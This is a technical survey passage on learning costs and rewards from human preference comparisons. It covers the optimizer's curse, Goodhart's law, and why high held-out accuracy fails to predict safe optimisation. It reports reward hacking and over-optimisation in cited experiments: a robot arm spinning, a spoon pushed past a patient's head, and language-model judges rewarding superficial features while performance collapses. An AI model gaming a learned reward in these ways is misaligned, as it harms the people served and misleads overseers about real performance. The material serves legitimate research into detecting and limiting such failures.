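Suppose 10,000 numbers describe an option, and training has left σ with a small meaningless weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, on each of them. Changing every number by 0.1, randomly up or down, moves σ by only about 0.1 because the effects mostly cancel. The best of 1,000 such changes lowers σ by about 0.3. But the gradient gives the sign of every weight, so a planner that uses it can move each number by 0.1 in the direction that lowers σ, for a total reduction of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. The classifier then gives the altered option a 99.995% chance of being preferred to the original, though the person may not be able to tell them apart.

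Removing these weights would barely reduce the training loss. If the recorded options differ from one another in the same random way, the meaningless contributions cancel in the training data too and hardly affect any prediction.

Adversarial examples work in the same way. They are inputs, typically images, altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Trabucco and colleagues use the technique to look for designs that their surrogate overrates, by taking 50 gradient steps from recorded designs towards higher predicted values.

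This is arguably extrapolation, since no recorded option has all 10,000 deviations lined up. But each number stays within its usual range, so limits on the individual numbers would not stop the planner. The danger also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With n weights of equal size, the best change is about √n times as effective as a typical random one, which is a factor of 100 in this example. A plan in the MPC experiments has only 20 numbers (two forces at each of ten time steps), so the factor is about 4.5.

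### Goodhart's law

Writers on AI often discuss these failures as examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types.

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for one also selects for the other. This is the optimizer's curse.
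- **Extremal:** selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This is extrapolation. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted where the cubic term is small, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure, or on something correlated with the goal, in a way that breaks the connection between them.
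- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The comparisons did not separate length from information, so the planner can lower its cost by adding length alone.

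The extremal type is the closest match for gradient search. The adversarial type does not fit, despite the term "adversarial example", because the planner has no goal apart from minimising σ. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* recalls an objection that the adversarial type depends on agents while the others are statistical. The writer was never sure of this objection and has since more or less dropped it, but it does seem to apply here, because an optimiser can find the weak points an opponent would look for even when there is no opponent.

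The writer also doubts that regressional errors belong under Goodhart's law, and engineers have a good reason to treat them separately from other Goodhart errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It offers "just use Bayes!" as a simple cure for regressional errors.

### When the planner should not expect disappointment

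To correct this problem, Smith and Winkler propose that the decision-maker start with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values before the analysis. The decision-maker then treats each estimate as evidence, updates the prior, and ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true values given all the evidence. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the posterior mean of each true cost is σ/2. The chosen trajectory then has a posterior mean of about −2.3, which matches its average true cost.

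Let m(T) be the average of the true cost v(T) given the data. The planner chooses T* using only the data, so the average true cost of T* given the data is m(T*). A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's name for this, "proper conditioning". Posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, which the decision-maker has, whereas ordinary estimates are unbiased given the true values, which nobody knows when they choose.

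The argument holds for any number of options and any search method. So if the prior is correct, minimising m leads to no disappointment on average, even with extrapolation and gradient search. But it doesn't always change the choice. Halving every score preserves the ranking, so the planner in the example gets the same trajectory with a more accurate forecast. The choice changes only where some scores are less certain than others, as with plans A and B.

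*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clear example of how a correct posterior mean behaves outside the data. In its simplified model of language-model training, the true value of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Comparing two answers then gives no information about a third, so the posterior mean of an answer that nobody compared stays at the overall average, and a planner gains nothing by choosing it. But real trajectories resemble one another, which is the reason for training a classifier on them, so the prior has to specify how much the cost of one reveals about the cost of another.

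### What training produces instead

Minimising the cross-entropy loss alone gives a maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This fit uses no prior, so the trained σ is not a posterior mean and does not pull a surprisingly good score back towards the average.

Adding an L2 penalty ρ‖θ‖² to the average loss over n pairs is equivalent to giving each parameter a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(2nρ). Training then finds the most probable parameters under that prior, which need not give the average cost. With the ρ of 10⁻⁶ that Krupa and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 158 for 20 comparisons and 22 for 1,000. This prior can hardly be anyone's real belief about an operator's taste, because that taste doesn't depend on how many comparisons the engineer plans to ask for.

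The prior is also very loose. The parameters are entries of the triangular matrices used to build Q and R. In the true cost, the largest entry is about 6.3 and all the off-diagonal entries are zero. Comparing the prior's width with these values is only rough, because the labels do not determine the overall scale, but a prior this wide would do little to penalise the large off-diagonal entries in the learned matrices.

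A prior that is too wide leaves much of the curse in place. If the engineer in the first example believed that true costs had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, they would treat 90% of each score as real. They would expect the chosen trajectory to have a true cost of −4.1 but get −2.3. The problem is worst outside the data, where the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The *AISC team report* on optimisation and Goodhart's law points out that the best actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have many observations.

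### When the true cost is not among the candidates

Even careful Bayesian averaging fails if the prior rules out the true cost. Suppose the engineer in the speed example considers only costs of the form −as, where a > 0. Each is lowest at the highest speed, so their average is too, and the planner still chooses 5. More data can't correct this, because the prior gives the cubic cost a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero.

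Now suppose the engineer gives equal probability to σ = −s and σ = −s + 0.1s³. Error-free comparisons at speeds between 0 and 1 fit both equally well, so each keeps a probability of one half. The average cost, −s + 0.05s³, is lowest at a speed of about 2.6, where it equals −1.7. If the cubic cost is the true one, the cart incurs −0.86 at that speed, slightly worse than the −0.9 of the fastest recorded run but far better than the 7.5 it would incur at a speed of 5. The guarantee holds only on average over the two possibilities, and the engineer has just one operator. If the engineer gives the cubic cost less than about a 13% chance, the planner goes back to a speed of 5.

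Abram Demski had argued that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional errors, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The argument assumes that the prior, or at least one of its hypotheses, is objectively correct, but a mixture of imperfect costs may be just another imperfect cost. Demski suggests that, in the worst case, the planner may sacrifice the true cost entirely if its weight is below one half and a plan does well enough under the other costs. A commenter replied that this requires the true cost to be roughly linear, and that a cost with steep losses is harder to sacrifice. The speed example partly supports this reply, because the steep cubic term holds the planner back, but only when the term's probability exceeds 13%.

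Demski thinks calibration, meaning that past predictions match outcomes on average, handles regressional errors better than a prior does. An engineer who has often seen the chosen plans fall short of their forecasts can correct the next forecast. This correction does not help with extreme scores that have rarely or never occurred.

### Errors in the model of the system

So far, the planner has known exactly what each sequence of inputs will do, as in the MPC experiments. If the engineer has to learn the dynamics f as well, the planner evaluates a predicted trajectory T̂ while the system follows a different one, T. The disappointment splits into two parts:

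v(T) − σ(T̂) = [v(T̂) − σ(T̂)] + [v(T) − v(T̂)]

The first bracket is the error in the cost and the second is the effect of the error in the dynamics. The planner minimises only σ(T̂), so it favours trajectories for which either error makes σ(T̂) too low. Suppose the 1,000 trajectories from before also have independent dynamics errors as large as the cost errors. The lowest learned cost becomes −5.6, but the true cost of that trajectory is only −1.9.

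*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du et al., 2022) describes this problem for learned dynamics. Powerful trajectory optimisers exploit the model, and the resulting plans often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Many researchers therefore use weaker planners, such as random shooting, which tries random action sequences and keeps the best. In the example with 10,000 numbers, this would mean settling for a fall of 0.3 in σ instead of 10.

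Dynamics errors are easier to discover than cost errors. The engineer can compare each prediction with what the sensors record, and every run supplies new training data. MPC also replans after each step, so it soon corrects for a bad prediction. None of this reveals an error in σ. Each new plan minimises the same wrong cost, and only another human judgement can show that it is wrong. When a language model gives a single answer, the reward model scores that exact text, so the cost error remains even though there is no dynamics error.

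When an engineer learns both the dynamics and the cost, their errors can also compound. Comparisons leave the cost of impossible motions undetermined (Section 2), which is harmless while the planner knows the true dynamics. But if a learned dynamics model predicts that a gripper can pass through the edge of a table, the planner will use σ to score motions unlike any that people compared, and may choose one because its score happens to be low.

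Janner and colleagues' own method, Diffuser, learns both parts but makes such plans less likely. It trains one model to generate whole trajectories like the recorded ones, and another to predict how much reward a trajectory will earn. As Diffuser generates a plan, it uses the gradient of the second model's output to push the plan towards higher predicted reward. The engineer chooses the strength of this push. A stronger push lets plans move further from the recorded behaviour and gives errors in the reward model more influence.

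## Does high accuracy on held-out comparisons show that a cost is safe to minimise?

Engineers usually check a preference classifier by setting some comparisons aside before training and counting how many it predicts correctly. High accuracy on these held-out comparisons does not show that the cost is safe to minimise. Accuracy measures how often σ correctly orders the kinds of options that people compared, but safety depends on how σ ranks the options that the planner finds. In the experiments below, costs with accuracies between 92% and 98% produced results ranging from good control to a robot arm that spun on the spot.

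### Three masses on springs

Krupa and colleagues simulated a controller that has to bring the three spring-linked objects from Section 1 to rest at a target. They took the pairs from 50 recorded trajectories and labelled them with a formula. For each size of training set, they fitted 20 costs from different initial guesses and kept the most accurate one on 500 test pairs. They then ran the controller with that cost for 30 steps from each of 200 new starting states.

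In the first study, the formula was a quadratic cost, so some setting of σ could reproduce all the labels. The table shows the true cost of the resulting motion, scaled so that the average cost is 1 for a controller using the true matrices.

| Cost used by the controller | Test accuracy | Average true cost | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.5 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.5 |
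| Learned from 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.6 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.2 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.5 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.4 |

An accuracy of 95% is less impressive given that random weights reach 82.6%. Most of the pairs are probably easy because the two trajectories start from different states. With the same linear controller, a run that starts twice as far away in the same direction has four times the cost, whatever the weights, so almost any quadratic cost will be lower for the run that started closer. The same-start rule from Section 1 would remove these easy pairs.

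The cost learned from 100 pairs was slightly more accurate than the one learned from 60, but its controller exceeded the ideal cost by 23%, compared with 11% for the 60-pair cost. The two costs differed in accuracy by only one test pair out of 500, so they were effectively tied, and the test could not show which would control better. The 100-pair cost also misordered two of its own training pairs, which the true matrices would have ordered correctly, so the fitting procedure had probably stopped short of the best solution. Only one cost was learned from each number of pairs, so the reversal could also be luck.

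The reported accuracies are probably a little too high. Choosing the best of 20 fits by their results on the test pairs is a small case of the optimizer's curse. The test pairs may also overlap with the training pairs. The paper describes drawing pairs at random from 50 trajectories, which form only 1,225 distinct pairs, but the largest training set and the test set together need 1,500. Neither problem affects the last two columns of the table, which come from new simulations.

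In the second study, the formula labelled the trajectory with the shorter settling time as preferred. Settling time is the number of steps until the objects come within 0.1 of the target and stay there. Ties went to the trajectory with the lower peak force. No quadratic cost can reproduce this rule exactly. Krupa and colleagues also removed the force limits so that the controller could settle faster, and repeated the study without the tie-break. The accuracies below are for labels with the tie-break.

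| Cost used by the controller | Test accuracy | Median settling time (peak force), with tie-break | Median settling time (peak force), without tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 (0.52) | 10 (0.52) |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 (0.51) | 10 (1.53) |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 (3.21) | 7 (3.06) |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 (2.38) | 5 (5.48) |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 (2.38) | 5 (6.38) |

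The cost learned from 20 pairs predicted preferences better than random weights did, but its controller took a median of 16 steps to settle instead of 10, and in at least one simulation it had not settled after 30. The tie-break may be the cause, because with so few labels, the ones that favoured low force could have led σ to give low force more weight than speed. Without those labels, the median returned to 10.

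With more data, the controllers settled faster by pushing much harder. Without the tie-break, the 1,000-pair controller used a peak force of 6.38, about 12 times that of the random controllers. Such forces were probably far larger than any in the recorded trajectories, so going beyond the recorded data helped here.

The recorded trajectories had a median settling time of 6 steps, faster than any of the controllers trained with the tie-break. This may be because the recordings were only 15 steps long. Springs oscillate, so a run that seems to have settled by step 6 might leave the target zone again at step 20, which would show up in a 30-step simulation but not in a 15-step recording. If so, the labels rewarded something slightly different from what the final test measured.

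### What the quadratic form rules out

The planner did so well with forces it had never seen because Q and R were positive definite. Errors in the weights could produce a poor compromise between speed and effort, but they could not make running away from the target lower the cost.

This can be made precise when the true cost is also quadratic. Suppose the learned cost of every trajectory lies between a and b times its true cost, where a is positive. Let T* be the trajectory with the lowest σ and T° the one with the lowest true cost v. Then

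v(T*) ≤ σ(T*)/a ≤ σ(T°)/a ≤ (b/a) v(T°)

If b is 1.5 times a, the chosen plan's cost is at most 50% higher than the best plan's. Any two positive definite quadratic costs satisfy the condition for some a and b, and the same a and b hold arbitrarily far outside the data because both costs grow with the square of the distance. The bound applies only to a single plan that the solver finds exactly, so it does not cover a controller that replans at every step. It also does not cover settling times, which are not quadratic.

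Convexity alone would not have been enough, because the straight-line cost σ = −s that sent the cart to its top speed in Section 3 was also convex. An input-convex neural network could fail in the same way, since its minimum need not lie where the person wants it. In the spring experiments, the known target built into the quadratic form put the minimum in a sensible place. Even random weights, with no training on comparisons, produced an average cost of only 1.83, so much of the good behaviour in these experiments came from what the engineers already knew.

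### Failures with 52,326 comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses three simulated tasks to study what happens without such a restriction. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

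They first trained an expert on the true reward, which was a formula. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the formula to label all 52,326 pairs of 324 such trajectories, then trained a small neural network on the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This network was the learned reward. As the planner, they used reinforcement learning to search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieved a high learned reward.

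| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

To check whether the 1.3% success rate was due to a failed search rather than a flawed reward, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. If the search had failed, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher, but it scored lower in all three tasks. On Itch Scratching, it scored 10.3 and nearly always scratched the itch, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored 16.6 and hardly ever did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 99.8% chance that a person would prefer the policy that hardly ever scratched the itch.

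This check can also give the opposite result. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the reward learned from the largest dataset, while the policy trained on that learned reward scored only 191. The search had failed to find behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward.

The learned rewards had errors that the test pairs could hardly reveal. In Reacher's training data, the speed of the arm's joints correlated slightly with how well the arm did, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. The network correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a spinning folded arm above both.

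A made-up example shows how a small weight on speed can make a cost unsafe to minimise even when its accuracy on held-out comparisons is high. Let σ be the arm's distance from the target in centimetres minus 0.05 times its speed. If all recorded speeds lie between 0 and 10, speed changes σ by at most 0.5, so the classifier misorders a pair only when the two distances differ by less than half a centimetre, and its accuracy will be high. But an arm that stays 20 cm from the target and spins at a speed of 1,000 has a cost of −30, while an arm resting on the target has a cost of 0.

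The one-sided distance problem from Section 2 recurred in Feeding. Nearly all recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth, and the robot tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Itch Scratching, the network gave too much weight to the movements of two arm joints, and the arm flailed in circles near the itch.

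More data and higher accuracy did not reliably produce better policies. On Reacher, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7, and its success rate rose only from 4% to 10%. In experiments with simulated labelling mistakes, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5%.

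Giving the network better inputs sometimes helped a lot. In Reacher, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. Removing such inputs did little for Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is needed to calculate the reward. Itch Scratching improved sharply once the network received an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. The positions and forces it already received were enough to work this out, but it had not learned to do so.

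Missing information was just as harmful. In one version of Feeding, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so that information was necessary only for judging the behaviour.

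These failures are not inevitable, as the 97.3% shows. Few runs strayed behind the patient's head, which was an obvious weakness in the data, but Krupa and colleagues had far fewer trajectories and their planner also left the recorded range. Their cost stayed sensible there because it was quadratic, and the neural network had no comparable constraint.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a simpler example in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. An agent walks across a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign that the agent has arrived, though it could calm the water by stopping anywhere. The comparisons did not distinguish between the goal and the water, so chance determined which one training settled on.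 In a version with lava on the grid, standard preference learning earned an average true return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the spread to how often training settled on the wrong feature.

### Why the test pairs are the wrong sample

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps. Suppose a spinning arm appears in one test pair out of 1,000. A classifier that gets every such pair wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but a planner that finds spinning will choose it every time.

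A large number of pairs can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Tien and colleagues tested on 1,770 pairs, but these were all the possible pairings of 60 trajectories, so the test did not cover any behaviour missing from those 60.

Tien and colleagues measured the mismatch with the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards over a chosen set of states and ignores differences that cannot change the best behaviour. On the states used to train the reward, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233), but on the states that reinforcement learning visited, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). An engineer who chose between the networks using the original data would have picked the wrong one. The same reversal appeared between rewards trained with and without labelling mistakes. It did not appear when the network had no information about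 the food. That reward was far from the true one on both sets of states, so ordinary held-out data can reveal some bad costs.

### An accurate cost can be too flat

In the cases so far, high accuracy was misleading because σ was wrong about options outside the test. A cost can also rank every option correctly and still be a poor guide for a planner that learns gradually. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem in policy gradient training, the usual way of training a language model on a reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If all the answers have almost the same score, the model learns little from them.

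Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward over the answers the model gives at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy doesn't enter the formula, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. In a simplified model of training, they also show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward but fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate reward gives a high score to one good answer.

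They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a published reward model standing in for the true preference. One of their rewards kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together, so it had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Others had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the model's own answers, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The perfectly accurate reward improved the model more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first few passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect rewards worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

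After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly an artefact, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate but flat reward. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, so the exact values mean little.

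A flat cost mainly slows planning, which wastes the engineer's time but does not send a spoon behind a patient's head. How much this matters depends on the planner. A solver that finds the exact minimum of a quadratic cost only needs the cost to rank the options correctly. The same is true of a planner that draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the best. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this kind of planner.

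In the same experiments, a reward trained entirely on a standard dataset had 76% accuracy on pairs from that dataset, but only 59% on pairs of answers from the model being trained. A reward trained entirely on that model's own answers had 63% accuracy on the standard pairs and 66% on the model's. Razin and colleagues report that rewards with high accuracy on the standard pairs and low accuracy on the model's own answers were poor training signals and tended to be exploited.

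### Do benchmarks predict the results of training?

Language model developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a large set of held-out comparisons. Whether the score predicts anything useful depends on how they use the reward.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also tried 113 reward models on a light form of search, in which a language model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

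They then used 17 of the rewards for full training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The language model scored 54.1 on a set of tasks before training. The last two columns below use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rewards | Benchmark score | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from the same model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
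| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking from 16 answers, but training on it raised the trained model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training on a reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised that score to 60.2. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same family as the model it trains, and found the same pattern with other benchmarks. A plausible reason the top-scoring reward model helped more with picking than with training is that picking selects among answers the original model already gives, whereas training leads the model to give new ones.

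The benchmark was still useful for ruling out very bad rewards. The PPO results are better than an engineer should expect to get, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Choosing that checkpoint requires a measure of true quality, which someone relying on a learned cost may not have.

Other studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship, and rewards of similar accuracy led to different outcomes. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model on each of 17 rewards. The rewards' scores on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their scores on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. The second benchmark was probably closer to what the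 trained models had to do.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. On three benchmarks, the judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. Each judge then supervised the training of a copy of the same model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model's performance kept improving while the other's collapsed. The judge from the run that collapsed had more often chosen correctly for unsound reasons, such as praising an answer for its bullet points when its real merit was sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of that judge's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge.

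Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with performance after training. When they counted a choice as correct only if the judge's reason was also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures need caution because there were few judges, their accuracies were almost equal, and another language model decided which reasons were sound. A numerical cost σ has no stated reasons to check, so the nearest equivalent is to look at which inputs change σ the most, as Tien and colleagues did when they traced the spinning arm to the weight on speed.

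Accuracy is still useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that checked answers against lists of criteria. The weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong judge agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Here a gap of at least ten points clearly mattered. The low correlations mostly come from comparing rewards that are already similar in accuracy, or from testing them on answers unlike those that training produces.

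### Testing the planner's own choices

In a more informative test, the engineer runs the planner, pairs each plan that minimises σ with a good alternative for the same task, and asks the person which is better. The alternatives could come from a hand-tuned controller, the operator's best recorded runs, or a planner that uses a different learned cost.

If the planner has found the minimum, σ never ranks an alternative above the planner's plan, so whenever the person prefers the alternative, σ has made an error that the planner is exploiting. Tien and colleagues ran this kind of test on their learned rewards, using the formula instead of a person to judge. The Reacher reward ranked 96.6% of ordinary pairs correctly, but it scored the spinning policy far above the one that reached the target.

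Such a test can be small. If the person prefers the planner's plan in all of 20 independent comparisons, the engineer can be 95% confident that it loses less than about 14% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the figure is about 3%. A single loss may be a matter of taste, but a failure as bad as the one in Reacher would show up within the first few comparisons.

The quality of the alternatives matters more than their number. Almost any plan beats a random controller, so winning such comparisons proves little. Good alternatives may be hard to find, since engineers turn to learned costs when they lack a good controller. Several imperfect alternatives still help, because a plan that exploits σ may lose even to a mediocre alternative. Rare but severe losses also need separate attention, because in preference comparisons a spilled spoonful and an injured patient each count as one loss.

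Recent work on language models applies the same principle by having a second judge grade what the model produces during training. *SeekJudge* (2026) did this for agents that operate computer programs. A learned judge supplied the reward, while a rule-based check recorded whether each task had succeeded. With one learned judge, the pass rate it reported rose 25.0 points more than the true pass rate over 75 training steps. With two others, the difference was only 4.2 and 2.9 points. The judge with the 2.9-point difference was also very strict, passing far fewer attempts than the rule-based check did, and its pass rate rose by only 7.9 points in total.

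Most tasks have no rule-based check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger language model from a different family grade the answers every 20 training steps, and tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger model's. The stronger model can also make mistakes, and the test misses any that both judges make. The difference in model family presumably makes shared mistakes less likely.

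Such a test can also be reassuring. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers and compared the learned reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers produced during training. The average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, and the gap between the two stayed flat. This comparison is much stronger evidence than accuracy on a fixed benchmark because it covers the answers the optimiser reached.

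Even so, the evidence applies only to the planner that produced those answers. If the engineer lengthens the horizon, relaxes a force limit or gives the search more time, the same σ may have a different minimum, and nobody has yet compared the new plans with any others.

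## How hard can a planner search before results get worse, and how is it held back?

A little search usually finds something better than a typical option, but a hard search can give a worse result than no search at all. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens when the learned cost keeps falling while the true cost rises. Where it begins depends on the comparisons used to train the classifier, the kind of search and the limits the engineer sets.

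### Measuring how hard a planner searches

Researchers usually measure search against a reference source, a process that produces ordinary options. For language models, this is normally the model before preference training. For a robot, it could be a collection of hand-tuned controllers. The planner chooses some options more often than the source produces them, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the following quantity over the planner's choices:

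log(probability under the planner / probability under the source)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 if the planner changes nothing, and log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, if the planner picks at random from the best thousandth of the source's options.

The simplest planner to analyse is best-of-N, which draws N options from the source and keeps the one with the lowest learned cost. Let u be the share of the source's options that a given option beats on learned cost. The winner's u is below x only if all N draws are below x, which has probability x^N. The winner's density is therefore N·u^(N−1), and averaging its logarithm gives

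KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats. The formula overstates the divergence if the source can produce the same option twice.

In a made-up example, suppose u is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the options from a source, and an option's true value (the negative of its true cost) is u − u^99. The true value rises with u over the first 95% of options, then falls to zero over the last 5%. A classifier whose learned cost keeps falling as u rises would order about 98% of random pairs from the source correctly.

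| N | KL (nats) | Average u of the chosen option | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

Drawing ten options gives much better results than drawing one, but drawing 100 is no better than drawing one, and drawing 1,000 is much worse. The learned cost improves with each increase shown in the table.

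### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised against them. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward gained over the original model follows

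- d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models have a smaller β. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The second falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

These formulas came from trial and error, but the first, chosen using values of N up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods (Section 2), with half the error of a quadratic fit in KL. Adding a correction for answer length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

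Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in results mainly to extrapolation. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only slow the improvement (Section 3).

KL is a poor measure for comparing different planners. In these experiments, reinforcement learning reached the same reward as best-of-N only at a much higher KL. Training can change a model in ways that raise the KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. An engineer who finds that best-of-N is safe up to 4 nats therefore still knows little about the safe range for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal learned reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

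### How much search the comparisons can support

Training the classifier on more comparisons should let a planner search harder before results get worse. Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. They found no simple formula for how the amount of data affects the results.

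Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, meaning that the planner's KL may not exceed K, they find that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive it from the simplified model in Section 3, where answers have independent, normally distributed true values. Let s be the standard deviation of those values. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. In this model, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

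s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses an inequality that holds for any quantity f: its average under the planner is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the source. Taking f as t times the gain, and using the formula for the average of e^f under a normal distribution, gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2

for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/s, gives s·√(2K).

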